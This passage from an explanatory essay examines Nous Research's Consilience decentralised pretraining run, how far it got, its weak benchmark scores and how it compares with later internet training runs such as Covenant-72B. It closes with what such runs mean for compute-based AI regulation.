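Participants did not earn cryptocurrency through Psyche. Nous had designed a system in which the coordinator would award points for completed work, and a second program on Solana would exchange the points for tokens. Galaxy Research reported that no training run had used it yet.

### How far the run got

Nous published little about the run's progress beyond a live dashboard. The section of its forum for training runs contains no reports on Consilience. The best remaining record is the list of models that the Psyche Foundation has published on Hugging Face, as it stood in autumn 2025:

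| 40-billion-parameter model | Last updated in 2025 | Downloads shown |
|---|---|---|
| consilience-v1-40b-init (the untrained starting model) | 30 April | 5 |
| consilience-40b-J4iA6BRm | 15 May | 4 |
| consilience-40b-CqX3FUm4 | 1 August | 332 |
| consilience-40b-7Y9v38s5 | 14 August | about 170,000 |

The Foundation doesn't explain in its list how the three trained models are related. The first was probably an early attempt or a test, since its updates stopped in the month of the launch. Lidin and colleagues evaluated the third. They call it the checkpoint from the "first run" and say it was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens.

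Galaxy Research's account of the training may explain the other two. The run went mostly smoothly, but the loss jumped a few times. The team went back to the last healthy checkpoint and added Skip-Step, a safeguard from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. Skip-Step ignores any update for which the loss or the overall size of the gradient is several standard deviations from its recent average. Nous may have started the third repository when it restarted training, but neither Nous nor Galaxy says so.

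The third model is unlikely to have been trained from scratch starting on 1 August, because it would have had to process 1.2 trillion tokens in 13 days, or more than a million per second. The later 36-billion-parameter run on Psyche managed 144,000 per second. Processing 1.2 trillion tokens over the 91 days from 15 May to 14 August would have required a similar speed, about 153,000 per second. The third model therefore probably contains most or all of the summer's training. The dates are only a rough guide, because editing a model's description also counts as an update.

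The jumps in the loss are weak evidence against DisTrO, because such jumps also happen in ordinary data centres, which is why the OLMo team needed a safeguard.

At 1.2 trillion tokens, the run had used 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10¹²) = 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the plan. Epoch AI puts the three largest decentralised pretraining runs, including Consilience, between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the top of that range is its estimate for Consilience, that implies about 2.5 trillion tokens, still only an eighth of the plan.

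The pace was a bigger problem than the jumps. At the summer's average speed, training on 20 trillion tokens would have taken a little over four years. DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens suggests that the run used only about 100 GPUs running continuously. Nous's GPUs were probably less efficient than DeepSeek's, so the real number may have been two or three times higher. Even that would be only a few participants of the minimum size.

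More GPUs would have solved this, since about 400 running at DeepSeek's efficiency could have finished the plan in a year. The computing used by August would have cost roughly $430,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and perhaps two or three times that in practice. Nous had raised $50 million in April, so lack of money probably did not force it to stop.

The exact date training stopped is also uncertain. Galaxy Research wrote in September 2025 or later that the run was still under way, and Lidin and colleagues called it "ongoing" in March 2026. But Psyche uploads a checkpoint after every epoch, and the last 40-billion-parameter model on the Foundation's list dates from 14 August, so both descriptions were probably out of date.

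### From "provability to performance"

Nous announced its change of course in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. The post is undated, but it describes Hermes 4, which came out in August 2025, as already released. A forum thread from 9 October, "Psyche - Future Directions," is probably about the same change, so the post most likely dates from September or early October.

Nous Research said Consilience had shown that training over the internet works for large models and datasets, and that Nous was now moving "from provability to performance". It did not mention the 20-trillion-token target or explain why it had stopped short. By describing the run as a demonstration, Nous changed its stated purpose after the fact. In May, it had presented Consilience as a base model for other people to build on, and a demonstration of the network would not have needed 20 trillion tokens.

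The next step was a set of small comparison runs, which Nous called ablations. In an ablation, researchers train several models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of data, to see which choice works best. Nous could run its ablations in parallel because it had rewritten Psyche's software to handle different kinds of models and training.

The Psyche Foundation's list shows six such models with about 4 billion parameters each. Judging by their names, one used FineWeb-Edu alone, another used DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages, and a third combined the two. The other three added text from PDFs, code, or both code and mathematics to that combination, so each mix differs from at least one other by a single ingredient. The team updated all six within about three weeks of the starting model they seem to share. Each needed about a tenth as much computation per token as Consilience.

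With these datasets, Nous reversed one of the principles behind Consilience. It had originally preferred broad data to datasets chosen to raise test scores, but it now wanted "the best open source pre-training datasets", several of which keep only pages that a classifier rates highly. Oddly, Nous ran these ablations only after its large run was over, although it explained that labs use ablations to choose their data for a large run.

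Nous said the results would give it a recipe for future base models. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have released one. It also doesn't appear to have published the annealed version of Consilience or a final report on the run. In May 2026, "Psyche - Future Directions" was still the latest announcement about Psyche on the company's forum.

Nous went on to train Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, using nodes in data centres. It did this by tuning a base model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, even though it had built Psyche partly to stop depending on other companies' base models.

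## What tests and outside observers said about the run

The only detailed test scores for Consilience appear to come from a competitor. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues at Covenant AI tested checkpoint 7Y9v38s5 as a comparison for their own 72-billion-parameter model.

### Test scores

All the tests were multiple-choice and "zero-shot", meaning the model saw no worked examples first. The testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. MMLU covers subjects from law to physics, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best continuation of a short description. In WinoGrande, it picks the noun that fits a gap in a sentence, and in PIQA, it picks the better way to do an everyday physical task.

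| | Chance | Consilience | INTELLECT-1 | Llama 2 7B | K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | | 40 billion | 10 billion | 7 billion | 65 billion |
| Training tokens | | 1.2 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (10²³ FLOP) | | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 25 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 41.7 | 65.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 31.1 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
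| WinoGrande | 50 | 57.0 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| PIQA | 50 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 |

Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on every test, despite using nearly five times as much compute. It also did worse than Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on a conventional cluster with less than a third of the compute. K2, another conventionally trained model, used about twice as much compute as Consilience and scored far higher.

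Consilience was only 1.3 points behind INTELLECT-1 on PIQA, so it had learned a fair amount about ordinary English and everyday objects, but it did no better than guessing on MMLU. The test's format can explain at most part of the MMLU score. The usual version requires the letter of the right answer, so a model that hasn't learned this format can score about 25% even on material it has learned. But Consilience was also nearly 14 points behind INTELLECT-1 on ARC, which the same software normally scores on the text of the answers, without letters.

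Covenant AI had an obvious interest in making rival runs look weak, but it used a public checkpoint and standard software, so anyone could repeat the tests. Nous doesn't appear to have published its own scores. A fairer complaint is that the table compares an unfinished model with finished ones, although the paper describes the run as "ongoing".

### Why the scores were low

Models usually improve a lot when the learning rate falls towards the end of training, because large updates keep pushing the parameters past their best values. If Nous used the common cosine schedule over 20 trillion tokens, the learning rate 6% of the way through the run would still have been (1 + cos(0.06π))/2, or about 99%, of its peak. Covenant AI had lowered its learning rate to a tenth of the peak before it began annealing.

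Stopping early probably isn't enough to explain a chance-level score on MMLU, though. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, from autumn 2025, reports that an early checkpoint of Covenant's model beat two other models trained over the internet, presumably INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, on every measure. The Covenant checkpoint was also unfinished and hadn't been annealed.

Annealing might have helped Consilience somewhat. Covenant AI later annealed its own model on 14.2 billion tokens, about a quarter of them instruction data. Lidin and colleagues found that this raised scores on harder tests and slightly lowered them on some easier ones.

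The training data is a more convincing explanation for the MMLU and ARC scores. Covenant AI trained on the heavily filtered DCLM, while Nous had chosen not to use FineWeb-Edu, which raises scores on these two tests. All the tests are in English, but code and other languages made up about a quarter of Nous's mix. If Nous mixed the data evenly, Consilience had been trained on only about 0.9 trillion tokens of English web text.

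The training data explains the low HellaSwag score less well. The FineWeb team chose some of its filters because they raised HellaSwag scores, yet Consilience scored 12.5 points below Llama 2 7B on that test. Something about the training itself probably also hurt the model.

The unfinished schedule may explain the model's weak results, and so may DisTrO. Compressing updates doesn't necessarily ruin a model, since Covenant AI compressed its updates 146-fold and its model reached 67.1% on MMLU. But Covenant AI's participants used AdamW between exchanges, whereas Psyche's nodes used DeMo, applied updates a step late and probably sent only signs. Nous doesn't seem to have published a comparison of that combination with ordinary pretraining at close to 40 billion parameters. The jumps in the loss may also have done some lasting damage.

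Finally, Lidin and colleagues could have made a mistake in loading the model, which has an unusual attention mechanism. A serious mistake would have pushed the HellaSwag score down towards 25%, so any such mistake must have been subtle.

The most likely explanation is a combination of training data poorly suited to MMLU and ARC, an unfinished training schedule, and some unknown loss in performance from DisTrO. Nous could have tested the effect of the unfinished schedule by training on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, which would have added only 4% to the compute.

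### Hermes 4.3

Nous Research later compared Psyche with conventional training by training Hermes 4.3 twice from the same 36-billion-parameter ByteDance base model, once centrally with AdamW and once on Psyche with DisTrO. Nous reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests and that training was as fast as it would have been in one place. It released both versions and published the model's test answers.

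This is decent evidence that DisTrO works for post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because ByteDance's pretraining had already given the model most of the knowledge that tests like MMLU measure. Post-training also uses far less text (Covenant AI used 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1% of its pretraining total), so errors from compression have less time to build up.

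The Psyche version's lead is also a little suspicious, because there is no obvious reason compression should improve a model. With only one run per method, the lead could be luck, or Nous's settings may have suited DisTrO better than AdamW.

A proper test would be to pretrain the same model on the same data twice, once over the internet and once centrally. Nous did this with a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 2024. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison by the start-up Pluralis Research, which used a different method from Nous's to train the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B over the internet. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference. Making such a comparison at Consilience's size would have roughly doubled the cost of the run.

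### Was Consilience the largest run?

When Nous Research changed course in autumn 2025, it called Consilience "the largest distributed pre-training run ever" by both parameters and dataset size. Taken literally, the claim is doubtful, because *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that Google and OpenAI had already trained Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Nous presumably meant runs over the ordinary internet.

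Within that category, the claim was mostly right at the time. Consilience had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, had 32 billion, but the company built it by further training an Alibaba model. The most serious rival was DiLoCoX, a method that researchers tested in June 2025 on a 107-billion-parameter model. 0G, a blockchain company that promotes DiLoCoX, describes it as a training framework, not a single downloadable model.

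Consilience's lead in data over INTELLECT-1 depends on whether Nous was counting the tokens it had planned to use, which were 20 times as many, or those it had trained on, which were only about 20% more. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute, which depends on both parameters and tokens actually used.

Covenant AI started its 72-billion-parameter run on 12 September 2025, at about the time Nous made its claim, and announced the finished model in March 2026. The main internet runs since 2024 compare as follows:

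| Run | Finished or announced | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Source of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors |
| Consilience | August 2025 (probably) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s or similar |
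| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone, mostly with consumer GPUs |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | GPUs rented from several providers |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Community contributors |

As of December 2026, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest run by compute. Consilience may still have trained on the most tokens, but the margin is too small to be sure, because Covenant AI can only estimate its token total from the number of participants and the speed of their hardware.

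Orion-100B has the most parameters of the six. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls it the largest run of its kind that he knows of. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped it after about two days to save money. It used about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B and was more a test of the system than an attempt to make a useful model. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also describes the 13-billion-parameter run as a systems test.

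According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the Bittensor blockchain network, which Covenant AI had used, was planning in April to train a much larger model, with a trillion parameters. The model it has since produced, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters.

### How Covenant-72B overtook it

Covenant-72B combined the ideas behind DiLoCo and DeMo. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then calculated how much each parameter had changed. From each chunk of 4,096 changes, it sent the 64 largest and kept the rest for later, as in DeMo. Each change sent took 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a chunk needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072, which gives the 146-fold compression.

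After every 20 minutes of computing, an exchange took about 70 seconds, at upload speeds of no more than 110 megabits per second. The GPUs therefore spent about 94.5% of their time computing, a larger share than in INTELLECT-1's training run across three continents.

Covenant AI's finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%), but it scored below both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Covenant AI's data and annealing mix probably raised its MMLU score, so the model's 43-point lead over Consilience doesn't measure how much better Covenant AI's training algorithm was.

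Covenant AI also seems to have attracted GPUs more easily. Unlike Psyche, it paid participants in cryptocurrency. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the network used the best 17. This supports Malhotra's argument that payment draws in hardware, although Covenant AI still had fewer participants than it expected and had to stretch its learning-rate schedule. Its minimum contribution, eight B200s, was also cheaper. Cruz estimates that these cost about $50 an hour to rent, while Psyche's apparent minimum of 64 H100s would cost $128 an hour at $2 each.

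Cruz objects that Covenant-72B was open in principle but not in practice, because almost nobody can afford even eight B200s. He attributes the problem to requiring every participant to hold the whole model, as Consilience also did.

Macrocosmos and Pluralis instead divide a model's layers among participants. Pluralis-8B was split into seven stages, and each machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, most of them with consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections. Avraham and colleagues report that the run produced 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as H100s in a data centre. The run came much closer than Consilience to the original idea of using idle gaming PCs, but it used about an eighteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

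### Can internet training catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet, including Consilience, had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

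Epoch AI didn't expect the trends to last that long. It was optimistic about bandwidth, because developers had not yet combined all the available ways of reducing communication. It was less optimistic about how many GPUs these projects could attract, and used two older networks to judge the possible scale:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4.
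- **Bitcoin** miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for a data centre that could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concluded that internet training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but were unlikely to catch up with the leading models this decade.

Growth since then has been much slower than the trend. If compute had kept growing 20-fold a year, the largest run in December 2026 would have used roughly 50 times as much as Consilience had by August 2025. Covenant-72B used 1.6 times as much, and no larger run seems to have followed it. The slow year makes Epoch AI's doubts look justified, though a single well-funded run could restore the trend.

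### Who could build AI

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, follows these runs in his newsletter, Import AI. In April 2025, he wrote that much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather enough compute to train powerful models. He said that if training over the internet worked well, "loose federations of organizations" could do so too. He also predicted an internet run with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. Covenant-72B was under way by then, though it finished three months later.

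When Nous announced Consilience, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 413* that its importance would depend on how widely the computing was spread. If the training used about four "blobs" of compute, it would be an interesting demonstration that did little to change who controls AI. Twenty blobs would be "very meaningful". Judging by the pace of training, Consilience was probably much closer to four.

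Covenant-72B did have about twenty participants, but Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, still called it mostly a demonstration because it used about 160 chips, while leading models used tens or hundreds of thousands. This seems right, and it means his earlier test was incomplete. Spreading a small run across more places doesn't give its participants much power if the model is years behind. Clark suggested that internet-trained models might end up on people's own devices while proprietary ones dominate the cloud. Anthropic is one of the companies that would lose influence if he is too pessimistic about internet-trained models.

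### What it means for regulation

In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues examined AI rules that assume a powerful model needs a huge data-centre cluster that governments can find, with an owner they can order to stop. Some rules also apply only above a certain amount of training compute. A developer could try to evade them by splitting a run among several cloud companies, so that no single company sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and argue that low-communication training makes it much easier.

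Some outside observers distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates computing in several places, and decentralised training, in which a community supplies the GPUs and nobody is in charge. Consilience was between the two, but closer to distributed training. Outside participants supplied GPUs and a blockchain program coordinated the steps, but Nous designed the model, chose the data and approved the participants. A government that wanted to stop the run could have gone to Nous or to the few owners of expensive GPU clusters.

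The run was also too small to fall under the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Nous planned to use about 50% of that amount but used about 3%.

Consilience weakens the assumption that all the GPUs for a training run must be in one place. Its apparent minimum contribution of 64 H100s is tiny compared with the clusters that regulators worry about, and a much larger run could in principle combine many contributions of that size. But DisTrO would be a poor choice for hiding such a run, because its nodes exchange data at every step. INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could lengthen or disguise such gaps.

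Kryś and colleagues still expect large companies to lead, because those companies can adopt any useful technique and have far more GPUs. They therefore think export controls on chips remain useful. They also see possible benefits in decentralised training, such as less concentrated power and a way to learn from private data without moving it. Governments may not need to intervene at all, they suggest, if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops good enough defences. Epoch AI concludes only that internet training limits what governments can achieve by regulating large data centres, because models below a certain size can be trained without them.

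Later runs challenge the rules more directly than Consilience did. Covenant AI let participants join without approval, and in Pluralis's design no participant holds the complete model. But people still control these systems. Pluralis runs a single service that admits every machine to a run. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* quotes Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, as saying that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie".
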